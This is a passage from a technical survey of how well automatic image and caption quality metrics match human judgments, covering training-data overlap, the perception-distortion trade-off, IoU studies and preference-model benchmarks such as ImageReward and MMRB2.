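A smaller training set may have caused some of this drop. The test set was therefore split into captions that occur in the training data and captions whose images do not. Memorization should help only with the first group, while a general loss of quality should affect both.

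| Gain in tau from the original training data | Duplicated captions | Unseen images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl | +6.4 | +1.2 | +5.2 |
| DENEB | +0.9 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.1 to 6.4 for Pearl and includes zero for DENEB. As a further control, Zhang and colleagues trained Pearl after removing the same number of similar items from the data but keeping the duplicates. This version kept the full gain on duplicated captions but showed almost no gain on unseen images.

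Pearl's gain also grew with training. The versions trained with duplicates led by 2.5 points on the duplicated captions after one pass through the data and by 10.4 after five. On the rest of the test set, all versions stayed within half a point of each other. DENEB's lead never exceeded 0.9 points.

The storage format probably explains part of the difference. Spica's training set contains each duplicated caption 6.4 times on average, once for every rating, while Nebula's contains it once. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on both, it gained 8.4 points from the duplicates in Spica and 3.2 from those in Nebula. The gain also depends on the type of model, since a simple linear model gained only about 2 points from either set of duplicates. Knowing the overlap alone isn't enough to tell how much it raised a published score.

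### Finding bad captions and ranking good ones

Zhang and colleagues also showed that Kendall's tau on these sets combines two abilities in one score, detection (giving low scores to captions that people gave the lowest rating) and ranking the remaining captions.

Among six captions, two each with human scores of 1, 2 and 3, twelve pairs have different scores. Eight of these pairs include a caption scored 1, so they test detection. The other four pair a 2 with a 3, so they test ranking. For this set, the variant of tau in the audit equals the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by 12.

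Suppose we rank the same six captions from worst to best with two metrics. In metric A's order, the captions' human scores are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2. In metric B's order, they are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3.

| | Detection pairs right | Ranking pairs right | Tau, all captions | Tau without the lowest-rated captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric A | 8 of 8 | 2 of 4 | (8 + 0) / 12 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Metric B | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | (4 + 2) / 12 = 0.50 | 0.50 |

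A has the higher tau, although it orders the decent captions no better than chance. The general formula is

tau = w₁ · (2 · AUC − 1) + w₂ · (tau without the lowest-rated captions)

where AUC is the share of detection pairs in the right order. The weights depend only on the human scores, not on the metric, and here they are 8/12 and 4/12. For metric B, AUC is 0.75, so the formula gives 2/3 · 0.5 + 1/3 · 0.5 = 0.5.

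On the Polaris test set, the weights are 0.45 for detecting the lowest-rated captions and 0.55 for ranking the rest. The best metric there has an AUC of 0.967 for detection and a tau of 0.33 on the remaining captions. Detection contributes 0.42 and ranking 0.18, so detection accounts for 70% of the total of 0.60. For the best metric on each of the other datasets, detection accounts for 61% on Composite, 86% on Flickr8k-Expert and 97% on Flickr8k-CF.

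Detecting the worst captions is now a poor way to tell metrics apart. On Polaris, all ranked metrics except the word-matching ones have an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97 on this task, while their tau on the remaining captions ranges from 20 to 33 (times 100). Many of the worst captions are so far off that they can be detected without the image. Zhang and colleagues compared each caption with its closest reference using only CLIP's text network, and on Polaris and Spica this separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all others with an AUC of 0.98.

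On all three recent test sets, CLIPScore has a higher tau than BLEU-1, which counts only single words, when all captions are included, but a lower tau once the lowest-rated captions are removed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the references help BLEU-1 measure small differences. CLIP's similarity depends little on how complete or well worded a matching caption is. RefCLIPScore, which also uses references, closes most or all of the gap.

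This reversal doesn't occur in the older collections. On Flickr8k-Expert and Composite without the lowest-rated captions, BLEU-1 has a tau of 28 and 29, respectively, while every ranked metric that isn't based on word matching, including CLIPScore, has at least 42. Acceptable captions may differ more in those sets, which would make the differences easier to see from the image alone.

### The 2026 ranking

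Zhang and colleagues ranked 33 metrics on the six test sets. They ranked a trained metric on a test set only if its training data contained none of that set's captions, with an exception for one shared caption in Composite. Where necessary, they retrained the metric without the duplicates. They also tested three general vision-language models that had no training on caption ratings as judges. Each judge rated captions from 0 to 9, and its score for a caption was the expected rating.

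The table gives tau times 100 over all captions for some of the main metrics. InternVL is the best of the three judges on the recent sets.

| Metric | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL judge, with references | 60.5 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| InternVL judge, without references | 58.6 | 61.1 | 53.4 | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| Ridge regression | 59.5 | 61.8 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 59.4 |
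| Polos | 58.9 | 60.6 | 52.6 | 54.7 | 58.8 |
| DENEB | 58.3 | 61.5 | 54.0 | 56.3 | 59.6 |
| Pearl | 57.6 | 61.0 | 54.3 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Rigel, with references | – | – | – | 59.0 | 66.3 |
| Rigel, without references | – | – | – | 59.9 | 64.1 |

On Polaris and Spica, the three judges with references rank highest, and every other metric is significantly worse than the InternVL judge in first place. The same judge ranks first on Nebula, but the test set is too small to separate it from six other metrics. Spica's test set includes nearly all of Nebula's ratings, so the three results aren't all independent.

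References raise InternVL's tau by about 2 points or more on the recent sets and on Composite, but lower it slightly on Flickr8k-Expert. The gain on the recent sets may be because annotators judged captions in relation to the references as well as the image. The judges do worse on Flickr8k-Expert because they are less able to detect its many unrelated captions. When those captions are removed, several of the judges are in the leading group there too.

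**Ridge regression**, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights, is about the simplest model one can fit to human ratings. Zhang and colleagues used the outputs of existing networks as its inputs, including those of SigLIP, a newer image–text network similar in purpose to CLIP. On the recent sets, it is 0.3 to 2.1 points ahead of Polos, DENEB and Pearl. Some of these gaps could be chance, but over all six sets it was significantly better in 8 of 18 comparisons with the three metrics and significantly worse in one, against Pearl on Composite.

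The networks that supply the inputs seem to matter more than the model that combines them. The regression performed about as well as Polos on the recent sets when both used the same CLIP outputs. Switching to SigLIP raised the regression's tau by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Further training on human ratings helps a judge on the older collections, where Rigel, which was trained this way, ranks first. The only public version of Rigel was trained on Spica with the duplicates included, so Zhang and colleagues couldn't rank it on the recent sets. They found no sign that the duplicates had improved its results, but their test was indirect and could have missed an effect of a few points.

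Removing the duplicates lowered Pearl's rank on Polaris. The original version would have come first in 99.8% of random resamplings of the test images, but the cleaned version came 12th. CLIPScore came 26th of 33 on Polaris. In 2021, only its own version with references did better than it on Flickr8k-Expert.

Someone who generates several captions for an image and keeps one needs a metric that can choose the better of two captions, but the recent sets provide little evidence about this ability. Polaris has only 539 pairs of captions for the same image with different human scores, compared with 14,605 in Flickr8k-Expert. InternVL with references picked the caption that people preferred in 72.8% of the Polaris pairs and 84.3% of the Flickr8k-Expert pairs. None of the differences between the eight best metrics on Polaris was significant.

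When a caption named two women but the picture showed a woman and a man, the trained metrics scored it high, while the judge scored it low, as people did. But judges also make mistakes, and this one marked down a correct caption because of a misspelled word. Small technical choices also affect the results. InternVL sometimes starts to write out its reasoning before it gives a rating, and two ways of handling this gave results 2.4 to 3.0 points apart on Flickr8k-Expert, more than the gap between some of the judges.

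The judges' training data may include many of the photographs and reference captions, which have long been public, but it is much less likely to include the human ratings. The judges are also slow. In tests by Hirano and colleagues, FLEUR took 3.7 hours to score three standard caption sets, while Pearl took under three minutes.

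## Viewing experiments on images with a known original or target

Reference-based metrics should do best on tasks with a single correct output. Researchers testing programs that remove noise from photographs, compress them or enlarge them (super-resolution) usually have the originals, because they damaged the images themselves. In viewing experiments, these metrics agree with human judgment fairly well when a program loses detail, but much less when it adds detail that was not in the original.

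### Choosing the closer of two patches

For the patch comparisons behind LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues asked online workers which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. Workers took about three seconds per choice. The patches were small (64 by 64 pixels) so that people would compare textures and edges instead of the picture's subject. Five people judged each test example, and a metric's score is the average share of people who agreed with its choice.

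| | All six test sets | Output of real programs | Super-resolution only | Colorization only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 63.2% | 60.3% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 59.8% | 65.1% | 58.1% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 69.8% | 65.3% | 71.5% | 65.3% |
| A second person | 73.9% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 68.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, so on the output of real programs PSNR is about halfway from guessing to a second person's score, and LPIPS is nearly four-fifths of the way. These figures are fairer than the overall averages, because two of the six test sets contain the kinds of distortion LPIPS was trained on.

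A network with random weights scored 64.3% over all six sets, slightly higher than PSNR and SSIM, so part of the advantage over PSNR requires no learning.

People can decide for themselves what "closer" means, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with less room for interpretation. They showed an original and a distorted patch for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and asked whether the two were the same. Methods that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93.

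In 2018, networks that classified photographs better also tended to match people's judgments better. This trend may not hold for newer networks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same patches in which more accurate classifiers could make worse perceptual metrics.

### Restorations with invented detail

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. When a GAN enlarges a photograph, it adds texture that looks real but may differ from the original. *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) collected human judgments of such images. It used 250 original patches, with 116 distorted versions of each, and gathered 1.13 million choices about which of two versions was more like the original.

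They converted the choices into scores using Elo, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of being chosen. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each metric and these scores for three kinds of super-resolution program.

| Metric | Traditional programs | Networks built for high PSNR | GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
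| SSIM | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| PieAPP (trained on human choices) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| PI (no reference) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.02 |

All five metrics do worst on GAN-generated images, where PI, the only reference-free metric, becomes almost useless. PI measures how natural an image looks, while the raters were judging how closely it resembled the original.

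The choice of metric also affects which program appears best. Among 12 super-resolution programs, RCAN had the highest PSNR, at 25.2 dB, and ESRGAN, a GAN, came 11th with 22.5 dB. People ranked ESRGAN first, with an average score of 1534 to RCAN's 1455, a gap that corresponds to ESRGAN winning about 61% of direct comparisons with RCAN. ESRGAN also ranked first on LPIPS, and the top six on LPIPS matched people's top six except that two adjacent programs were swapped.

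The raters were asked about similarity, so a preference for attractive pictures doesn't explain this result. Gu and colleagues suggest that people barely notice when dense texture is slightly out of place, whereas most metrics compare images position by position. To test this, they made LPIPS's features less sensitive to small shifts. Its correlation on GAN images rose only from 0.486 to 0.514, so misplaced texture seems to be only part of the problem.

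They also altered ESRGAN's images to improve one metric at a time while keeping PSNR constant. Even the images with the best LPIPS scores contained serious artifacts.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved that a better measure of error can't fully solve the problem. They distinguish *distortion*, the average error compared with the originals, from *perceptual quality*, how closely a program's outputs as a group follow the statistics of real images.

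Suppose a damaged picture of two pixels could have come from either of two equally common originals, one with values (100, 0) and the other with values (0, 100). The program can't tell which is correct, but it has two sensible options:

- **Pick one at random.** Half the time the error is zero. Otherwise both pixels are off by 100, and the mean squared error is 10,000. The average is 5,000.
- **Answer (50, 50).** Both pixels are always off by 50, so the error is always 2,500.

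The gray blur halves the error, although no real picture in this example looks like it. If the program returns the blur for a share q of pictures and picks at random for the rest, its average error is 5,000 − 2,500q, so it can only get below 5,000 by returning some blurs. To average 3,000, it must return the blur 80% of the time. An ideal observer judging whether a picture was real or restored would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 50% if the program never returned the blur.

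Blau and Michaeli proved the general version for every measure of distortion. As the permitted average error falls, the smallest possible deviation from the statistics of real images stays the same or grows. Below a certain error, some deviation is unavoidable.

Measures that don't reward averaging have the same problem. If only an exact match counts, and one original occurs 60% of the time and the other 40%, the best strategy is to return the more common one every time, so the other never appears. Blau and Michaeli demonstrated this with noisy images of handwritten digits, with some blank images included. The more noise they added, the more often the most probable answer was a blank image.

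The theorem has several limits:

- It applies only if the damage destroys information, so that more than one original is possible.
- It concerns averages over many images and doesn't show which of two restorations of one photograph looks better.
- It measures realism as a mathematical distance between two distributions of images. Which distance best fits human perception is an open question.
- It rules out improving both qualities only for programs that are already near the limit. A poor program can become more accurate and more realistic at once, and PSNR may then track human opinion.
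- It doesn't imply that realism is expensive. For squared error, perfect realism at most doubles the minimum error, which costs 3 dB of PSNR. In Blau and Michaeli's comparisons, the trade-off also tended to be milder for measures that capture the content of images.

ESRGAN's PSNR was 2.7 dB below RCAN's, about the loss one would expect from the theorem for a program that produces realistic images. Accuracy still matters, and Blau and Michaeli note that medical imaging may need low distortion more than realism. They recommend reporting one metric that uses a reference image and one that doesn't.

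### Diffusion-based restoration and compression

Many newer restoration programs use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps. These programs can add objects that were never there or change a face. For *DISRQAD*, Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues (2026) collected 205,578 ratings of 14,000 enlarged images from ten diffusion programs and four others. The raters used a five-category scale from "very poor" to "excellent" and saw neither the original nor the small input image. The table gives Spearman correlations with the average ratings.

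| Metric | Other programs | Diffusion programs |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| SSIM | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet version) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| TOPIQ, with a reference | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Q-Align, no reference | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Across 51 standard metrics, the median correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Some of this drop may occur because the images in a group are close in quality, which lowers correlations whatever the metric. The results also vary a lot between diffusion programs. Q-Align's correlation was 0.71 on images from one program and 0.18 on those from another.

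LPIPS had a much higher correlation on PIPAL's GAN images, but PIPAL's raters judged likeness to an original. In the *DISRQAD* experiment, a sharp, attractive face could get a high rating even if it belonged to the wrong person. A reference-based metric would correctly penalize that face for not matching the original, and so disagree with the raters. This can't be the whole explanation, because metrics without a reference did poorly too. Kukuzei and colleagues also trained a small reference-free model on other enlarged images, and it reached 0.50 on the diffusion programs.

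Some experiments ask separately which image people prefer and which is more faithful to the original. *Recovering What Matters, Transferring Only What Is Reliable* (2026) tests a program that enlarges a photograph with the help of a second, related photograph. Twenty people made 1,200 choices between its images and those of three other programs. They preferred its images in 84.2% of cases without seeing the original, and found them more faithful in 89.3% of cases when they could see it. One program can thus do better on both measures, as the theorem allows. *Super-Resolution in The Right Latent Space* (2026) asks about fidelity and sharpness in a single question, with the original in view, so readers can't tell which of the two decided a vote.

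Viewers don't always prefer the method with the best LPIPS score either. *MagnifiQ* (2026) compares its restoration program with FaithDiff, which scored better on LPIPS and a similar metric. Raters preferred MagnifiQ's images more often, though the study had only five raters and 50 pairs.

Compression involves a trade-off among file size, error and realism, and *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli extended their analysis to include file size. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that the compression programs with the best PSNR needed two to three times as many bits to match the visual quality of those designed for human viewers. *VLIC* (2025) similarly reports that a diffusion-based program did better than two earlier programs on measures that track human judgment but worse on PSNR.

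At extreme compression, a program has to generate most of the detail that the compressed file doesn't contain, but people can still compare the results with the original. In *CADC* (2026), 25 people saw an original next to three reconstructions made from about 0.0075 bits per pixel, or less than 400 bytes per photograph, and chose the one most consistent with the original. They chose the new program's reconstruction in 58.5% of the 600 comparisons, and those of its two diffusion-era rivals in 29.0% and 12.5%.

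### Boxes with the same IoU

In *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error*, Strafforello, Rajasekar and colleagues (2022) tested whether people see two errors in a box's size or position as equal when the errors have the same IoU. More than 70 people, recruited from research groups and among the researchers' peers, took part in four online surveys.

Two surveys, with 72 and 96 images, varied the size of the boxes. The boxes had the right center and shape but were too small or too large, with an IoU of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. For an object that fills a 100 by 100 box, an IoU of 0.5 can mean a box with sides of 71 or one with sides of 141. The small box cuts off the object's edges, and the large one contains the whole object and some background.

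People preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for small, medium and large objects. At 0.9, the difference was hard to see and most had no clear preference. When they had to accept or reject single boxes, a majority accepted large boxes even at an IoU of 0.3, which the usual threshold of 0.5 counts as a miss. At 0.5, they clearly accepted small boxes only if the object was large.

The other two surveys used 20 images each and moved the box to one side, always with an IoU of 0.5. For objects with a distinct front and back, people preferred the box that covered the front and clearly accepted only that one. For symmetrical objects, most people had no preference.

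Strafforello and colleagues derived the boxes from the correct ones instead of using a detector's output, and their participants were not a sample of the public. Their results also apply to people looking at boxes, whereas a robot that has to grasp an object might do better with a box that is too small.

People may be better at noticing the kind of error than its size. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites a finding that it is difficult to train people to distinguish IoU values between 0.3 and 0.7. A different display may help for some uses. In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?* (2024), people worked more efficiently with detected objects, and coped better with inaccurate positions, when each object was marked with a dot at its center instead of a box.

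IoU is also used to score masks, which mark an object pixel by pixel. The preference for large boxes may not apply to masks, because a mask is meant to trace the object's outline, and one that is too large does this as badly as one that is too small.

### Puzzles with a picture as the answer

A generated image can also have a known target if the request is a puzzle. In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 such puzzles in a benchmark called RIG-Bench. A generator might have to draw the missing cell of a pattern, the way through a maze or the product of a chemical reaction.

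They compared each output with the correct image in two ways. LPIPS and the cosine similarities of CLIP and DINO (another image network) measured resemblance. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, also had access to the correct image and rated the output by a written rubric, with 65% of the weight on correct reasoning, 20% on structure and 15% on visual quality. Here are five of the nine generators, with the judge's scores for the nine types of puzzle that all of them could attempt:

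| Generator | Judge (0–100) | DINO | CLIP | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 59.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| GPT Image 1 | 37.6 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| FLUX.2 | 26.4 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 (video) | 21.6 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| BAGEL | 16.8 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The video generator has the best resemblance scores of all nine but one of the lower scores from the judge. A video changes little from one frame to the next, so its last frame, which counts as the answer, often stays close to the input. For a maze, the correct image is the input with a red line through it, so an unmarked copy is nearly identical to the correct image but doesn't solve the puzzle. Without the two video generators, the resemblance scores agree much more closely with the judge's, and DINO ranks the top three in the same order as the judge does.

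To check the judge, twelve people rated the outputs of all nine generators on 500 puzzles without knowing which generator had made them. The judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with theirs, and the judge ranked the nine generators in the same order as the raters did. Agreement on individual outputs was generally weaker within a single type of puzzle. The median Pearson correlation across the eleven types was 0.60, and the correlations ranged from 0.52 for matching a style to 0.90 for recognizing a shared activity.

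Liu and colleagues do not report how well LPIPS, DINO or CLIP correlate with the ratings of these twelve people. The benchmark therefore shows that these resemblance scores disagree with a judge that people largely support, but not how much worse than the judge they would do at matching the same ratings. *CLPIPS* (2026) tests LPIPS directly against people's judgments on other generated images. It reports a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with people's similarity rankings, which rose to 0.52 after training on such rankings.

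## Held-out human choices between generated images

Most text prompts have no correct image to compare against, so researchers test a metric by how often it agrees with people's choices between images generated from the same prompt, using prompts held out of training. Metrics trained on human preferences usually beat CLIPScore on this test, but their accuracy varies widely depending on which images people compared and which pairs the researchers kept.

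### ImageReward's own test

Xu and colleagues held out 466 prompts with 6,399 pairs of images. They compared ImageReward with CLIPScore, with a similar score based on the BLIP network, and with an aesthetic score, which rates an image's beauty without using the prompt. On another 371 prompts with eight images each, they checked how often the image with the highest score under each method was also the one people had ranked best.

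| Score | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of eight images found |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 54.8% | 27.2% |
| Aesthetic score | 57.4% | 30.7% |
| BLIP score | 57.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 39.6% |

The scores in the second column are less impressive than they look. Annotators could tie two images for first place, so a random pick would succeed between 12.5% and 25% of the time, and CLIPScore is barely above that range.

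On 466 test prompts, ImageReward picked the image annotators preferred about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (65.3%), but agreement between annotators was measured on a different set of 40 prompts. The annotators for the test prompts agreed with the researchers more than the other annotators did, so their choices may be easier to predict. On the 40 prompts, ImageReward agreed with the annotators' majority vote on 70.5% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with that vote on 73.4%.

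Xu and colleagues also advertise that ImageReward outperforms CLIPScore by 38.6%. Its lead in accuracy is only 10.3 percentage points. The 38.6% seems to come from a separate experiment, in which three annotators ranked the three images that each metric scored highest out of 9, 25 or 64. ImageReward's images beat CLIPScore's in 69.3% of comparisons and lost in 30.7%, a difference of 38.6 points. The same subtraction reproduces the advertised leads over the aesthetic score (39.6%) and the BLIP score (31.6%).

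### Ranking six generators

To compare generators, the researchers had six models each make ten images for each of 100 prompts. They chose each model's best image for each prompt, then ranked the six chosen images. The table shows how often each generator won and where three automatic scores ranked it.

| Generator | Wins | ImageReward | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openjourney | 507 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
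| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 463 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| DALL-E 2 | 390 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 362 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Versatile Diffusion | 340 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| CogView 2 | 74 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Spearman correlation with people** | | **1.00** | **0.60** | **0.09** |

The FID column isn't fairly comparable with the other two. Xu and colleagues computed FID on smaller images made from captions from a photograph collection, whereas people judged images made from real users' prompts. When ImageReward scored images made from the same captions, its correlation fell to 0.77, still far above FID's 0.09.

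One generator, CogView 2, also has a large effect on these correlations. All three scores ranked it last, which was easy because it won so rarely. Without it, CLIPScore's correlation would be 0.30 instead of 0.60, and FID's would be −0.60 instead of 0.09. Even with it included, about one in eight random orderings of the six generators would have a correlation of at least 0.60.

ImageReward's perfect order is much less likely to be luck, since a random order would match only once in 720 tries. But the paper's own authors ranked the images, following the rules they had written for the annotators who supplied ImageReward's training data. The result shows that ImageReward learned those rules well enough to order these generators. People with other priorities might have ordered them differently. The authors also saw only each generator's best image out of ten, while the automatic scores were averages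 over all ten, so the two rankings measure slightly different things.

### Easy pairs, hard pairs and home advantage

*DPOK* (2023) tested ImageReward on simple prompts, using pairs of images in which people had marked one as good and the other as bad. ImageReward picked the good image in 86.1% of pairs for prompts about color, 79.7% for location and 73.7% for the number of objects. On the 466 user prompts in Xu and colleagues' test set, it picked the image people preferred in 65.1% of pairs. Part of the difference is that only one image in each simple pair met the request, while both images for a long user prompt may be acceptable.

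These figures could suggest that ImageReward accurately assesses where objects are and how many there are. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by keeping the image the same and changing the prompt, so that differences in how attractive images are couldn't affect the result. For example, given a photograph of a cup on a table, the prompt "a cup on a table" should score higher than "a cup under a table". Chance is 50% in every column.

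| Score | ImageReward's test set | Word order (Winoground) | Position (WhatsUp) | Counting (CV-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1% | 55.4% | 48.9% | 57.8% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 54.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 55.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.7% | 54.2% | 50.0% | 56.2% |
| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 66.9% | 85.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no preference training | 56.6% | 83.4% | 97.0% | 70.5% |

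Judging positions therefore probably contributed little to ImageReward's 79.7% on location prompts in *DPOK*. An image that fails a prompt about two objects may be missing one of them, which is easier to detect than a wrong position.

The last two rows suggest that training on preferences makes a model better at predicting choices and worse at checking what a picture shows. Some of the gap may come from comparing HPSv3 with the wrong starting network. Su and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as its starting network, but Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, name the older Qwen2-VL. In a cleaner test, Su and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data themselves, and it also lost visual understanding, even when they changed only its last four layers. Mixing in training pairs with one image and two prompts improved both choice prediction and visual understanding, so the loss isn't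 inevitable.

Each score also tends to do well on data similar to its training data, so comparing them on only one test set would be misleading. On ImageReward's test set, ImageReward beats PickScore by 65.1% to 61.6%. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, Kao and colleagues measured 61.1% for ImageReward, while the PickScore paper reported 70.5% for PickScore.

### Newer generators

Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, collected human choices between outputs of newer systems, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and FLUX. The full benchmark, MMRB2, has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, writing answers that mix text and pictures, and reasoning about images. Here are the results for images generated from text:

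| Evaluator | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 51.0% |
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| VQAScore | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, as a judge | 64.1% |
| GPT-5, as a judge | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, as a judge | 74.4% |

With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so CLIPScore is indistinguishable from guessing and ImageReward is only slightly better. Across the four tasks, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy ranged from 74.4% to 79.5%, and GPT-4o averaged 59.7%. Agreement among human annotators was 95% to 96% on the three tasks for which Hu and colleagues report it.

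Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scores do badly because they were trained on images from weaker generators. That is plausible, but MMRB2 also leaves out easy pairs, which lowers accuracy regardless of which generator made the images. Preference training still helps. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model that Hu and colleagues list as the base for UnifiedReward and HPSv3, gets 50.4% as a judge, and those two models score 9 to 10 points higher.

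A specialized score can also do much better than these. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 pairs, some from recent generators. The model writes weighted criteria for each prompt before it scores the two images. It reached 72.0% on the same task, close to Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy can be much lower for graphic design. On one test set in *PosterReward* (2026), ImageReward got 49.3%, PickScore 44.1% and HPSv2 43.7%, so the last two ranked the wrong image higher more often than the right one.

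Accuracy on MMRB2 seems to matter in practice. When Hu and colleagues had seven judge models each pick the best of eight outputs, the judges that were more accurate on MMRB2 generally made better picks, with correlations above 0.8. Having GPT-5 choose raised FLUX's score on another image benchmark from 73% to 79%. Repeating a judgment up to nine times and taking the majority answer helped much less, adding about 1 point for the GPT and Gemini models and nothing for Qwen3-VL.

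On the reasoning task, GPT-5 was biased toward answers with images, which an overall accuracy figure would not show. When one answer contained an image and the other only text, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time if they preferred the answer with the image, and 38.9% of the time if they preferred the text.

### Why people agree so often on MMRB2

Annotators agreed on 65% of pairs in the ImageReward study and on 95% in MMRB2. MMRB2's choice of pairs would raise agreement by itself, though its annotators may also have been more careful.

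Three people rated each pair of outputs on a seven-point scale from preferring one to preferring the other. Hu and colleagues then removed pairs that had widely spread ratings, an average near the middle of the scale, or no majority. About half the pairs remained, and the reported agreement is only for those.

Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 95% of people preferring the same image, and half are close, with a 60–40 split. Two random people agree on 90.5% of the clear pairs and 52% of the close ones, or 71% overall. Dropping the close pairs raises agreement to 90.5% without any change in people's judgments.

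Using the same ratings to select pairs and to measure agreement inflates the figure further. If three people chose by coin toss, all three would agree on about a quarter of the pairs, and keeping only those pairs would give 100% agreement. MMRB2's rule is looser and its annotators didn't choose at random, but its human figure doesn't show how often a new person would agree with them.

Another filter lowers the judge models' figures. Before any person rated the pairs, nine judge models compared each pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues removed the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Judges probably get most of the removed pairs right. The filter may also have lowered the figures for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than those for Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't among the nine judges as the other three were.

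The gap between 74% and 95% is therefore wider than it would be on a random sample of pairs. The filtering also helps, because a wrong answer on a clear pair is more likely to be a real mistake than a difference in taste. *RubricRM* shows how much the labels can matter, since the same model scores 74.1% on the benchmark GenAI-Bench and 84.5% on GenAI-Bench-Verified.

### Accuracy within a prompt and across prompts

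Every pair so far compares two images for the same prompt. Pooling images from many prompts and counting how often a good image outscores a bad one can give a very different figure.

An easy prompt has three good images and one bad one, and a hard prompt has one good image and three bad ones. Score X depends only on the prompt. Score Y ranks the images within each prompt perfectly but is higher for every image from the hard prompt than for any image from the easy one.

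| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Accuracy within prompts | Accuracy when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score X | All images 0.8 | All images 0.2 | 50% | 75% |
| Score Y | Good 0.4, bad 0.3 | Good 0.9, bad 0.8 | 100% | 44% |

A tie counts as half right. X is useless for choosing between two images of the same thing, but it looks better than Y in the pooled test. Scores trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can behave like Y because they have no fixed zero point.

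Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*, measured both kinds of accuracy. They needed a score that could separate good and bad images for the same prompt, since they planned to train a generator on the differences. They checked each score against three sets of verdicts on whether an image matched its prompt:

- **An object detector's.** It marked 357,500 images from one generator, BAGEL, as correct or incorrect.
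- **GenAI-Bench's.** Three people had rated each of 9,600 images from six other generators.
- **Their own raters'.** Five people, one of them an author, judged 300 BAGEL images for 30 prompts.

| Score | Detector | GenAI-Bench | Own raters | Detector, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenVQAScore | 75.0% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| ImageReward | 63.0% | 70.7% | 60.8% | 59.3% |
| PickScore | 57.7% | 71.8% | 65.1% | 61.1% |
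| CLIPScore | 58.9% | 61.6% | 55.3% | 53.7% |
| Aesthetic score | 50.7% | 63.0% | 51.7% | 49.7% |

The first three columns give accuracy within prompts. On the detector's verdicts, pooling lowers ImageReward's accuracy and raises PickScore's, which reverses their order.

QwenVQAScore is VQAScore with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge. It leads partly because all three sets of verdicts concern how well the image matches the prompt, whereas PickScore and ImageReward also learned to reward beauty. On MMRB2, where people gave an overall preference, VQAScore and PickScore score nearly the same. QwenVQAScore is also unreliable as a pass-or-fail check. With a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted more than half of the images that the detector marked as incorrect. Each of the five raters agreed with the other four on 94.4% of pairs, though only pairs with clearly different average ratings counted.

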